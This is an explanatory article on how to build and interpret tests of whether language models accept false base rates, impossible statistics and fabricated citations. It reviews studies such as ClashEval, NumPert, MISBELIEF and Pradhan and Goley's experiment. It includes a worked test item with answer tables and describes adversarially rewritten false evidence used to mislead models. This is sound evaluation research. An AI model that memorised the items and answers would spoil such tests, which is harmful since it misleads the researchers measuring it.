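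The designer has to run this control on every model, because models differ greatly in how strongly anchors affect them. Bini and colleagues told models that a wheel of fortune had produced 10 or 65 and then asked what percentage of United Nations members are African. In 100 runs each, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro never showed the human pattern of anchoring, while Claude 3 Opus showed it in 57 runs and Llama 3 70B in all 100. These models date from 2023 and 2024. The prompt told them to reach their estimate by moving up or down from the wheel's number, so a number mentioned in passing may have less effect.

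### True figures that look false

If the model knows every population in a set well, only the true figures will be familiar to it. It could then get every item right, and appear to judge statistics well, by ignoring the statistics in the prompts and relying on the figures it already knows. For example, it would answer 46.5% whether it was told that 8% or 27% of the men have colour deficiency.

To expose such a model, the set also needs true figures that are far from the model's own estimates. Suppose the model also estimates a base rate of 8% for a second population, but the documented rate is 27%. The same two numbers can then be used for both populations, with 8% true and 27% false for the first, and the reverse for the second.

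| | Expected figure (8%) | Surprising figure (27%) |
|---|---|---|
| True | Colour deficiency | Second population |
| False | Second population | Colour deficiency |

A model that ignores every statistic will now fail on the second population, where it should have accepted 27%. A model that accepts every statistic will get that case right but will also wrongly accept 27% for colour deficiency. Only a model that gives the true 27% more weight than the false one shows discernment. The comparison has to use the surprising figures, because the weight on a stated figure is undefined when the figure equals the model's own base rate. The expected figures are still useful for checking that a familiar number doesn't change the answer.

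Both surprising figures are equally far from what the model expected, so it needs some other reason to treat them differently. It may be less sure of its own estimate for the second population, in which case it should accept the surprising figure there more readily. The designer can check this by asking the model for a range as well as a single estimate. If the model is equally sure of both its estimates and nothing else in the prompt distinguishes the two figures, it should weight them equally, and a discernment of zero would not be a mistake.

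To find true figures that will surprise the model, the designer can ask it about a long list of documented rates and keep the ones it gets badly wrong, or use statistics published after its training ended. With the first method, some of the apparent errors will turn out to be mistakes in the record or differences in definition, so these populations need the most careful human check.

### Errors in both directions, at several rates

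False figures should be too low as often as they are too high. For example, a model might always answer with the test's sensitivity, 60%. In the version with the inflated 27%, this answer is 0.38 of the way from 46.5% to 78.7% in log-odds, so the model seems to give the false figure that much weight. In the version with the deflated 2%, using the false figure would lower the answer below 46.5%, but 60% is above it, so the weight is −0.38. The average is zero, which is right for a model that never used the figure. If all the false figures were inflated, this model would seem to partly believe them, and so would a model that habitually overstates risks.

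The set also needs tests of different strengths. If a model answers 60% to the version with the true base rate of 8%, it may be repeating the sensitivity, giving the base rate 0.78 of its proper weight, or giving the test 1.24 times its proper weight. Adding a weaker test, which flags 60% of men with the deficiency and 30% of men without it, distinguishes these three mistakes. They would produce answers of 60%, 23% and 17%, respectively, while the correct answer is 14.8%.

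Several true base rates are also necessary, including some above 50%. Shavit notes that demonstrations of base-rate neglect usually use low base rates. At a base rate of 8%, a model that underweights the base rate and a model that adds a little to every probability both answer too high. At 80%, the first model answers too low, while the second still answers too high.

### Templates and textbook problems

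Covering all these combinations takes many prompts, so templates are useful. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes how Malberg and colleagues created 30,000 tests, five for each combination of 30 biases and 200 scenarios. Each test usually pairs a control template with a treatment template, and a scenario about a manager's decision fills the gaps. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) expanded 220 templates into 5,500 instances and 27,500 prompts for each model and temperature setting.

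Templates keep the wording constant and make numbers easy to vary. But the 25 instances from each template share its flaws, so 5,500 instances provide far fewer than 5,500 independent tests. Templates also suit stipulations better than false claims, because any number can go into "X% of the applicants", while a real population has its own documented rate and reference class. A sentence that suits eye conditions may also sound odd about loans. A sensible compromise is to write the sentences about each population by hand and have a program fill in the numbers, names and test results.

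Many researchers have used published problems instead of writing their own. *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) gave seven models twelve tasks, nine classics from psychology and three easier rewordings. *Machine Psychology* (2023) criticises studies that reuse such items word for word, because those items may have been in a model's training data, and recommends new or procedurally generated items in several wordings.

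Familiar problems are especially misleading when the base rate is false. In the usual mammogram problem, 1% of women have breast cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of them and for 9.6% of the others, so a woman who tests positive has a 7.8% chance of having cancer. If a designer changes the 1% to 30%, the answer that takes the new figure at face value is 78%. A model that replies 7.8% may have rejected the false figure or may be reciting the textbook answer, and the designer can't tell which from the reply alone.

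*Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023) shows how hard it can be to identify the source of an answer. In March 2023, ChatGPT answered a question about a forty-year-old woman with a positive mammogram with a figure of approximately 7.7% and gave no calculation. In August, it answered 10–20% and called this a speculative estimate. The March figure could have come from either memory or arithmetic.

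The taxicab problem has a different fault. In it, 85% of a city's cabs are green and 15% are blue, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was blue. The probability that it was blue is 41%. Because the city is imaginary, its share of blue cabs is whatever the problem states, and changing that share tests only whether the model reads the new number.

Jack's description is just as famous. Bini and colleagues classed the answers from GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B as rational in all 100 runs, and those from Claude 3 Opus as rational in none. The perfect scores might reflect good reasoning, familiarity with the problem or both.

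One way to check whether a model relies on familiarity with a problem is to change the story but keep the structure. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) did this with the trolley problem, the dilemma about diverting a runaway trolley. One version asked whether diverting it is moral, another asked the model to choose, and a third turned the choice into an aeroplane crash. Only Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B were consistent across all three. Familiarity is not the only possible cause of the other models' inconsistency, because judging an action differs from choosing it. The check is easier to interpret with base rates than with moral dilemmas, because two problems with the same numbers have the same answer whatever the story.

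### One item in full

All versions of the colour-vision item share this text:

> Researchers selected men of northern European descent at random and gave each a three-second colour-vision test on a screen. The test flags 60% of men who have an inherited red–green colour deficiency and 6% of men who do not. Erik was one of the men, and the test flagged him. How likely is it that Erik has an inherited red–green colour deficiency? Answer with a percentage to one decimal place.

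The versions differ only in the sentence before it. The last two columns give the correct answers for a model that has its own base rate of 8% and accepts any stated prevalence as true. The last column applies when the text reads "and the test did not flag him".

| Version | Opening sentence | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No statistic | None | 46.5% | 3.6% |
| True | A recent survey found that 8% of men of northern European descent have an inherited red–green colour deficiency. | 46.5% | 3.6% |
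| False, too high | The same sentence with 27% | 78.7% | 13.6% |
| False, too low | The same sentence with 2% | 16.9% | 0.9% |
| Irrelevant, high | A recent survey found that 27% of men of northern European descent changed their phone company last year. | 46.5% | 3.6% |
| Irrelevant, low | The same sentence with 2% | 46.5% | 3.6% |

Six versions with two possible results make 12 prompts, and adding the weaker test makes 24. The designer starts a new conversation for each prompt and repeats the prompt because a model's answers can vary between runs.

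Suppose a model answers 46% without a statistic and 47% with the true one. When the test flags Erik, the model answers 70% after the inflated figure, 25% after the deflated one, and 48% and 45% after the irrelevant numbers. Each false figure has moved the answer about two-thirds of the way towards the one that follows from taking that figure at face value. Anchoring can explain only a small part of this, because the irrelevant numbers barely changed the answer. A habit of giving high answers would not explain the drop to 25%.

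## How far the false figure can stray from what the model knows

The colour-vision item states false rates of 27% and 2%, while the true rate is 8%. A model might not detect the error if the false rate were 9%, and it might reject a rate of 80% outright. How credulous a model looks therefore depends partly on how far the false rate is from the true one.

### Altering numbers by degrees

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, measured this effect with the kind of documents a search tool retrieves. They collected 1,294 questions in six subject areas, each with a passage containing the answer, and then altered that answer. For drug doses, sports records and news, they multiplied the correct number by factors between 0.1 and 10. They moved years by up to a century, and replaced names and places with alternatives ranging from similar to comical. Six models answered each question without the passage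 and then with it.

The more the altered answer differed from the correct one, the less often the models adopted it. For example, GPT-4o on its own gave the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine as 20 mg, while the original passage correctly gave 30 mg. GPT-4o adopted the passage's figure when it was 30 or 45 mg, but kept its own answer when the figure was 3, 12 or 300 mg. However, when a model's own answer was right and the passage was wrong, GPT-4o still adopted the passage's answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%.

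Models also adopted the passage's answer less often when they were more confident in their own. Wu and colleagues estimated confidence from the probabilities that a model assigned to the words of its own answer. The slope ranged from about −0.1 to −0.45 depending on the subject. At −0.45, a model that is 10 percentage points more confident adopts the passage's answer 4.5 points less often.

Both trends are in the direction Bayes' rule requires, since a reader should believe a figure less when it is surprising. But these models date from 2023 and 2024, and they only had to give the number itself, whereas in a false-base-rate item the model has to work out a probability from the number.

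### What newer experiments find

Newer models almost always accept a false statement when the prompt contains only that statement and the question. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 factual questions, mostly about creative works, and placed a one-sentence false answer before each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%, and how well known the subject was made little difference for either model.

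The rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0% when the models had given their own answers earlier in the conversation. In that case, both models adopted about 95% of the false answers on obscure subjects but only 71% or 72% on famous ones. Stating its own base rate first can make a model more resistant to a false one, which is a good reason to ask for the model's own rate in a separate conversation.

Instructions had the largest effect. When the prompt warned that the document might contain errors and told the models to use their own knowledge, Claude and GPT-5.5 adopted 6% to 8% of the false answers, but DeepSeek V3 still adopted 71%. These results apply only partly to base rates, because the size of an error can be measured for a base rate but not for the name of a film director. The models also knew only 40% to 62% of the answers unaided, so deferring to the document was often reasonable.

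*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) compared a model's response to contrary advice with the response Bayes' rule prescribes. The model was somewhat less swayed when its initial opinion was strong, but it still lost more confidence than advice that was 80% accurate justified.

In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested much more extreme contradictions. They took 203 questions comparing medical treatments, together with reports of the trials that answer them, and replaced the treatment throughout with an invented word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a dangerous substance such as mustard gas. Nine models then judged whether the replacement's results were higher, lower, no different or uncertain.

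Given the trial reports, the models answered much as they had about the real treatments. In one breakdown, 40% to 60% of answers matched experts' conclusion about the original treatment, and 20% to 40% were "uncertain". Even when the models were prompted to question implausible claims, each model's share of "uncertain" answers was less than 13 percentage points higher than its share for the real treatments.

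Distance from the models' prior knowledge seems to have had little effect here, since they treated mustard gas much like an invented word. But the prompts asked for an answer given the trial reports, so a model that summarised them was arguably following instructions. A model that rejected the mustard gas trials could also only answer "uncertain", whereas a model that rejects a dose of 300 mg can answer 20 mg instead. A false base rate is more like the dose in this respect, because the model has its own figure to give.

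### When a difference is too small to notice

*NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) altered numbers in claims that fact-checkers had rated true, left the evidence unchanged, and asked models whether each claim was still true. One version raised the number by 10% and spelled it out in words. Another multiplied it by 0.5, 0.6, 1.4 or 1.5, rounded it and put "about" in front. A third replaced it with a random number of the same length.

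| Model | Raised by 10% | Multiplied by 0.5 to 1.5 | Random number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 57% | 68% | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69% | 88% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 89% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84% | 95% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 94% | 89% |

The table gives the share of altered claims that each model correctly labeled false. Every model missed the 10% changes most often, though spelling out the number may have contributed to these misses. One model treated the difference between a claimed $330,000 and a documented $300,000 as minor.

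Models could compare the claim with evidence in the same prompt. But a false base rate contradicts only what the model remembers, so a 10% error should be even harder to notice. Such an error would also barely matter, since raising the rate of colour deficiency from 8% to 8.8% changes the correct answer about Erik from 46.5% to 49.1%.

Warning the models made them stricter about true claims as well. After Aarnes and Setty added examples of altered claims to the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on caught 87% of the 10% changes, up from 83%, but accepted only 63% of the unaltered true claims, down from 72%. An experimenter who uses such a warning should check whether it has made the model better at telling true claims from false ones or only more suspicious.

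### Points, ratios and log-odds

Multiplying a figure by a fixed number works better for doses than for shares of a population. Tripling 8% gives 24%, but tripling 41% gives 123%, which is impossible. The ratio also depends on which share is counted. If the share of people who are ill rises from 1% to 5%, it becomes five times as large, while the share who are healthy falls only from 99% to 95%.

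Errors of the same size in percentage points can have very different effects on the posterior. After a positive test with a likelihood ratio of 10, raising the base rate by 4 points from 1% to 5% raises the posterior from 9.2% to 34.5%, but raising it from 41% to 45% raises the posterior only from 87.4% to 89.1%. In log-odds, the first change is about ten times as large as the second.

| Change in the base rate | Percentage points | Larger rate ÷ smaller rate | Log-odds |
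|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | 4 | 5.0 | 1.65 |
| 41% to 45% | 4 | 1.1 | 0.16 |
| 8% to 27% | 19 | 3.4 | 1.45 |
| 8% to 2% | 6 | 4.0 | 1.45 |
| 80% to 95% | 15 | 1.2 | 1.56 |

Log-odds are the best of the three measures for choosing false base rates. They never give a rate above 100%, and the distance is the same whether one counts the ill or the healthy. The distance also stays the same after a test result, as in the disease example.

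The choice between percentage points and log-odds matters less near the middle of the scale. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025), an experiment on how numbers in a prompt influence a model's estimates, used pairs of numbers 55 points apart, from 10 and 65 up to 35 and 90. If the numbers are read as percentages, each pair is between 2.5 and 2.8 apart in log-odds. A pair of 1 and 56, also 55 points apart, would be 4.8 apart in log-odds.

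How surprising a stated figure is depends on both its distance from the model's estimate and how sure the model is of that estimate, so no fixed scale of distance can measure it. Suppose a model estimates a rate of 8% for two conditions, with a likely range of 6% to 10% for one and 2% to 27% for the other. A stated rate of 27% is far outside the first range but only at the edge of the second. In log-odds, the distance from the estimate to the stated rate, divided by half the width of the range, is 5.2 for the first condition and 1.0 for the second.

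Researchers can rate how plausible a false claim is when there is no numerical distance to measure. In *Task Matters* (2025), a language model rewrote passages to make their contradictions less plausible, and two other models checked the results. For base rates, such ratings could show whether a false figure becomes less believable as it moves further from the figure the model knows.

### Which distances reveal the most

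A moderately false figure should shift a sound reader's estimate more than an absurd figure would. For example, a reader might think that 8% is the most likely rate of colour deficiency, with uncertainty that follows a bell curve in log-odds with a standard deviation of 0.5. This reader expects the source to be right 90% of the time and, when it is wrong, to give any figure between about 0.4% and 64%, with every point in that range equally likely on the log-odds scale. The table shows how the reader should respond to different stated rates once the test has flagged Erik, assuming that a reader who doubts the figure falls back on 8%.

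| Stated rate | Answer if the reader fully accepts it | Credence in the figure | Sound answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 57.7% | 97% | 57.4% |
| 19% | 70.1% | 86% | 67.9% |
| 27% | 78.7% | 39% | 64.7% |
| 40% | 87.0% | 1% | 47.6% |

When the false figure is 12%, a credulous reader and a sound one give nearly the same answer. At 40%, the sound reader's answer is almost the same as 46.5%, the answer of a reader who ignores every statistic. Only the figures in between, especially 27%, distinguish all three readers. The sound reader's answer rises and then falls as the false figure increases, so a model whose answers keep climbing towards 87% is not discounting the figure for its strangeness.

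The turning point depends on how uncertain the reader is. If the standard deviation were 1 instead of 0.5, the reader should still be 73% confident in the 40% figure and answer 82%. An experimenter therefore needs to test false figures at several distances from what the model knows about each population.

A figure can also be so strange that the model corrects it. When Aarnes and Setty put a minus sign before percentages in true claims, many models treated it as a typo, and without examples they rejected only 25% to 63% of these claims. A model might similarly read a prevalence of 270% as 27.0% and base its answer on a figure the designer did not intend.

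### Rates the model cannot check

A model cannot use its memory to check a rate that dates from after its training. On the news questions in *ClashEval*, the six models answered 6% to 11% correctly without the relevant news article and 91% to 97% with the correct article, so they had to trust the article to do well. Their confidence was a poor guide to whether they knew the answer. Without the article, Llama 3 gave its answers an average probability of 61% but got 7% right.

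A later date can make a surprising figure credible only if the rate can change fast enough. Unemployment in the United States rose from 3.5% in February 2020 to 14.8% in April, a move of 1.57 in log-odds, which is larger than the move from 8% to 27% in the colour-vision item. A model whose training data ended that February might have judged the April figure false. Inherited colour deficiency can't change that quickly, so a survey that reports 27% is suspect whatever its date.

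Many rates also have no single true value. The broadest official measure of American unemployment, which includes people who want full-time work but have only part-time jobs, is usually nearly twice the headline rate. If the scenario does not name the measure, both figures are defensible. The designer should then choose a false figure outside the range of defensible ones and measure its distance from the nearest. If a rate could reasonably be anything from 4% to 8%, a stated 12% is 0.45 from the top of the range in log-odds and 1.19 from the bottom.

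The predictors of a model's resistance may also differ for changeable facts. According to Jeripity Venkata, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) found that a fact's changeability predicted resistance to a document better than its subject's popularity. In his own questions, mostly about stable facts such as who directed a film, popularity predicted resistance, but the number of edits to the subject's database entry did not. If a test set mixes stable rates, such as those of inherited conditions, with changeable ones, such as unemployment, the results for each group should therefore be reported separately.

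### Calibrating the distance to each model

The designer first estimates the model's own rate by asking for it perhaps 20 times and taking the median answer. How surprising the false figure is to the model depends on its distance from this rate, which can differ from its distance from the truth. If the model believes that 12% of the men have colour deficiency and the true rate is 8%, a stated 27% is 1.45 from the truth in log-odds but only 1.00 from the model's own rate.

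The designer then places stated figures at fixed log-odds distances above and below the model's own rate. For a model that answers 8%, distances of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 give about 12%, 19%, 28% and 39% above it, and 5%, 3.1%, 1.9% and 1.2% below. The designer drops any figure within the range of defensible rates and tries the rest on a few populations that will not appear in the final test. If the weight the model gives the stated figure falls as the distance grows, most of the final items should use the distances where it falls fastest. If the weight never falls, the model accepts even extreme figures, and the designer should keep the full spread of distances to show this.

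One objection is that tuning items to each model gives the models different tests. Suppose a second model's own rate is 15%. The designer then has to state 43% instead of 27% to keep the figure 1.45 away from that rate. If the second model rejects the figure more often, the designer cannot tell whether it is more sceptical or was given a figure further from the truth.

A designer can avoid this by giving every model the same wide set of stated figures and calculating the distances afterwards. The 27% figure is then at a distance of 1.45 for the first model and 0.74 for the second. With enough figures, the designer can compare how quickly each model's reliance on the stated figure declines with distance. This method takes more prompts and doesn't remove differences in how confident the models are in their own rates. But it also shows how the models respond to identical documents, which matters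 to anyone choosing a model to read real reports, because a real report contains the same errors whichever model reads it.

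## Precision, method and citations: what makes a fabricated statistic credible

A model may trust a false base rate of 27% more when it comes with a sample size and margin of error, or with a journal citation, than when it appears alone, even though the figure is equally wrong in each case. Pradhan and Goley studied this in detail by giving models estimates backed by statistics that the described studies could not have produced.

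### Four colleagues and one estimate

Each prompt is a workplace chat in which a senior colleague, an outside institution, an in-house analyst and a third party estimate the same quantity. Someone then asks an AI assistant for its best estimate. The quantity is either a base rate (the share of customers a company keeps or the prevalence of a disease in a county) or the return on an advertising campaign.

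In one version of the disease chat, the analyst puts the prevalence at 2.0%, while the health officer estimates 9.0%, hospital data indicate 8.5% and school nurses' reports indicate 8.0%. In another, the analyst's figure is 10.5% and the others range from 2.5% to 3.0%. The diseases and counties are invented, so the model has no base rate of its own for them. The analyst's figure therefore conflicts only with the other sources, unlike a false base rate.

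The analyst presents the estimate in one of six ways, shown here for the disease chat.

| Presentation | What the analyst adds to the estimate |
|---|---|
| Bare claim | Almost nothing |
| Sound method | A model that combines wastewater samples, emergency visits and clinic tests |
| Sound method, valid statistics | The same method, with a margin of error and a correlation of 0.71 |
| Sound method, impossible statistics | The same message, with a correlation of 0.97 |
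| Unsuitable method | Technical terms from a procedure that does not fit the task |
| Unsuitable method, with statistics | The same terms and a favourable test result |

The six models were Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, and two models with public weights, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think. Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence with a Source Preference Index:

index = (model's estimate − consensus) / (analyst's estimate − consensus)

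The consensus is the mean of the other sources' figures. The index is 0 if the model's estimate equals the consensus and 1 if it equals the analyst's figure. In the first disease chat, the consensus is 8.5% and the analyst's figure is 2.0%, so an estimate of 4.6% gives an index of (4.6 − 8.5) / (2.0 − 8.5) = 0.6.

This index is similar to the weight on the stated figure, but it uses the consensus instead of the model's own base rate and measures distances in percentage points instead of log-odds. The difference in scale matters at low prevalences. An index of 0.6 corresponds to a weight of 0.43 when the analyst's figure is 2.0%, but to 0.73 when it is 10.5%. The index is therefore safest for comparing different presentations of the same estimate, which is its main use in the experiment.

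### Three impossible statistics

In the retention chat, the analyst reports that 75% of 2,400 customer accounts stayed, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. The interval expresses how far the estimate might be from the truth because of sampling chance. For a sample of this size, the margin should be about 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400), or 1.7 percentage points, for an interval of 73.3% to 76.7%. The reported margin of 0.03 points would require about 8 million accounts.

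In the advertising chat, the analyst compares 14 regions, some that saw a campaign and some that did not, and reports a p-value of 0.00003. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the campaign had no effect. A permutation test calculates it by comparing the difference under the actual split of the regions with the difference under every other possible split. There are 3,432 ways to choose 7 regions out of 14, so the p-value cannot be below 1/3,432, or about 0.00029.

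In the disease chat, the analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater and clinical data. Random error in two measurements limits how strongly they can correlate. The expected limit is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, where reliability is the share of a measurement's variation that is not error. Pradhan and Goley put this limit at 0.75 or lower. They also cite published correlations of up to about 0.87, so the limit is not strict, and 0.97 is highly implausible rather than impossible.

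The confidence interval is the only figure a reader could identify as false using basic statistics and the numbers in the message. The limit on the p-value assumes a permutation test, which the analyst never mentions.

None of these flaws makes the estimate impossible, since 1,800 of 2,400 accounts is exactly 75%, but they are reasons to distrust the analyst. A reader who misses a flaw, however, has good reason to find the evidence more impressive, because the interval is narrower, the p-value smaller or the correlation higher than in the valid version.

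### How much influence the impossible figures had

When all the other sources disagreed with the analyst, a sound method with valid statistics raised the index by 0.445 on average compared with a bare claim. Adding impossible statistics to the sound method increased its influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did. Unsuitable methods had little effect, so technical language alone did not persuade the models.

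Pradhan and Goley argue that a rational reader should find impossible statistics no more credible than no statistics. An impossible figure could even make a claim less credible, since it suggests carelessness or invention. The average of 74% hides a large difference between subjects. The next table shows the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on the estimate, where 25% would mean equal influence. These shares are not directly comparable with the 74%, because they average over chats in which some sources agree with the analyst.

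| Model | Retention: no statistics | Valid | Impossible | Disease: no statistics | Valid | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% | 76% | 84% | 88% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 48% | 43% | 51% | 62% | 68% |
| Qwen3 32B | 33% | 44% | 40% | 55% | 63% | 65% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 35% | 65% | 51% | 74% | 90% | 95% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% | 61% | 69% | 76% |

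In the retention chat, Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 gave the analyst almost exactly the same influence with the impossible interval as with no statistics, which is what Pradhan and Goley recommend. In the disease chat, all six models gave the analyst more influence with the impossible correlation than with the valid one. A reader would respond this way if they understood that a higher correlation is better but did not know that it cannot exceed 1.

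To test whether the models found the analyst's number credible or were only drawn towards it, Pradhan and Goley asked them to name the most credible source instead of giving an estimate. With impossible statistics, the models named the analyst in 76% to 100% of cases, compared with 7% to 36% for a bare claim. Opus again differed in the retention chat, where it named the analyst 98% of the time with the valid interval but only 52% with the impossible one.

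### Noticing a flaw without discounting it

The models could often find the flaws when that was their only task. Pradhan and Goley showed them only the analyst's message and asked them to review it for statistical problems. The models criticised every message, including the valid ones, so only reviews that named the actual flaw count as successes. Every model identified the impossible interval in at least 95% of its reviews. Five models identified the flaw in the correlation in 75% to 97% of reviews, and GPT-5.4 did so in 20%. None identified the flaw in the p-value in more than 23%.

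In the chats, the models rarely raised these objections. The five models whose reasoning Pradhan and Goley could read questioned the interval in 12% to 29% of runs, and the other two statistics in at most 6%. After questioning a statistic, they usually endorsed the analyst anyway. In one run, Opus called the interval "extraordinarily narrow" but still judged the analyst's figure the "most methodologically rigorous" and answered 75%. But Sonnet endorsed the analyst in only 48% of the retention runs where it had questioned the interval, and OLMo in only 32% of the disease runs where it had questioned the correlation.

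A model that questions a statistic but still endorses the analyst's estimate is not always making a mistake. The analyst had described a sound method and the others had not, and most models preferred the analyst even without statistics. The mistake is to give the estimate more weight because of a statistic the model believes is impossible, and endorsement alone does not show whether a model did this. The frequencies are also rough, because a human reader and the automated judge agreed only moderately about what counted as questioning.

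In the review task, unlike in the chats, the models saw only one source and had an instruction to look for problems. Adding such an instruction to the chats helps separate the effects of these two differences.

### Telling the models to check

Asking the models in general terms to think critically had little effect. Asking them to check that each source's statistics were consistent reduced the analyst's influence in all six models, whether the statistics were impossible or valid. Only Opus discounted the impossible statistics much more than the valid ones.

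Pradhan and Goley also tried a checklist of relevant questions, such as whether the precision fits the sample size. They consider it unrealistic because whoever writes it must already know which flaws to expect. The table gives the index for the analyst alone.

| Model | Impossible, no checklist | Valid, no checklist | Impossible, checklist | Valid, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
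| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

With the checklist, the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models, from 0.10 or less to between 0.11 and 0.28. The checklist therefore improved discernment, although Pradhan and Goley conclude that no prompt made the models selective. Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 did trust valid statistics less with the checklist, while Qwen and OLMo trusted impossible ones more.

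### What the models represent internally

Pradhan and Goley looked for these distinctions inside Qwen and OLMo by training probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. They trained each probe on one subject and tested it on another. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes that separated suitable from unsuitable methods scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo, but probes that separated valid from impossible statistics scored only 0.52 and 0.56. When the models read only the analyst's message, the probes for statistics averaged 0.87 and 0.88, counting consistently reversed answers as successes. The chats therefore seem to weaken a signal that the models otherwise have. Although the probes found no general signal of invalid statistics in the chats, one trained and tested on the retention chat alone scored 0.995 in OLMo, so that model did represent the impossible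 interval in some form, perhaps only as an unusual string of digits.

Pradhan and Goley acknowledge that every chat had the same four-source structure and that their probes may have missed a more complex signal. Their causal tests on the models' internal activity also made the models answer without reasoning first, so the results may not describe what happens during long reasoning. Each kind of flaw appeared in only one subject, so the experiment cannot show whether the models handled the interval better because it is easier to check or because it came in a chat about customer retention.

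### Evidence rewritten until it looks credible

False evidence can also gain credibility from dates, names and news outlets. *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a test called MISBELIEF. GPT-4.1 wrote 4,800 false claims based on real news articles and, for each one, three social-media comments hinting that it was true. It then criticised each comment's authenticity and rewrote it, for five rounds.

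One claim was that a solar eclipse would disrupt phone signals across Latin America. The first comment only expressed surprise that eclipses could do this. By the third round, the comment described interviews with astronomers on Televisión Nacional de Chile.

The table shows how the comments changed and how strongly GPT-5 believed the most subtle false claims, on a scale from 1 to 5. Without comments, its average was 1.94.

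| Round | Average words | Mentions a date or time | Names one of five major news outlets | GPT-5's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 22.7 | 3.8% | 0.8% | 1.72 |
| 1 | 41.8 | 35.4% | 17.4% | 3.57 |
| 3 | 50.6 | 43.8% | 26.5% | 3.91 |
| 5 | 52.3 | 45.8% | 28.2% | 3.97 |

The first drafts of the comments made GPT-5 slightly more sceptical, and most of the later increase in its belief came in the first round of rewriting. That round made the comments longer, added dates and sources, and removed obvious errors, so the results don't show which change mattered most. The test also didn't include true claims with equally polished evidence. It is often sensible to believe a claim more after reading what looks like a sourced news report, and two human experts also found most of the rewritten comments credible.

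Reasoning did not protect the models. After three rounds, Qwen-turbo's average belief in the most subtle claims was 4.05 with reasoning and 3.36 without. Warnings about the probable intent behind the comments helped. With warnings written by GPT-4.1, GPT-5's average fell from 3.91 to 2.81. But Wan and colleagues tested only false claims, so the warnings may have made the model more suspicious of everything.

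False evidence can mislead without precise figures, a stated method or citations. In *Worse than Zero-shot?*, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) paired 2,648 claims by American presidential candidates with Reddit posts. Every system they tested judged the claims less accurately with retrieved posts than with no documents. They classified a post as misleading if it had led GPT-4 to the wrong verdict, so every post in that category was already known to mislead a model.

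### Citations can provoke doubt

If models deferred to citations, a fabricated citation would make them accept more claims, whether true or false. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) tested this in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* with 110,282 claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine. They combined true and false claims with real and fabricated citations, each with an author, a publication and a year. Another language model, Qwen3-8B, judged whether each response contained false information.

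Fabricated citations increased errors on true claims in all seven models, by 3 to 22 percentage points. Real citations also increased these errors in six of the seven. On false claims, fabricated citations reduced errors in three models, increased them in three, and barely changed them in the seventh.

| Model | True claims, fabricated citation | False claims, fabricated citation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +22.3 points | Fewer errors |
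| GPT-5.4 mini | +19.6 | Fewer errors |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +15.0 | Fewer errors |
| Gemma 4 31B | +10.2 | More errors |
| Phi-4 Mini | +3.8 | More errors |
| Gemma 3 4B | +3.7 | More errors |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +3.2 | Almost no change |

Khurana and colleagues attribute the errors on true claims to pressure from authority. But a model that deferred to a citation supporting a true claim should have made fewer errors. For Llama, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude, a simpler explanation is that citations made the models more likely to reject any claim, which reduced errors on false claims and increased them on true ones. Neither explanation fits Phi-4 Mini and the two Gemma models, which made more errors on both kinds of claim.

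The citations may have caused some of this suspicion. About half came from a different field than the claim, and the citations for general knowledge that were meant to be real pointed to existing publications on unrelated subjects. A model that questions a true fact because its source looks irrelevant has noticed a real problem with the citation.

The wording of the citation had a consistent effect on errors, but the prestige of the publication did not. Citations that opened with a phrase such as "According to" usually led to the most errors, while those that gave only an author and year led to the fewest in six of the seven models.

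### Why precise numbers persuade people

People also use precision as a cue to how confident others are, an effect studied in *Show Me the Numbers* (Jerez-Fernández, Angulo and Oppenheimer, 2014). Pradhan and Goley compare their results with this psychological study. They write that the effect fails in people when the precision is recognisably impossible, but persists in models. However, they did not test people, and the retention results suggest that the effect does fail in some models.

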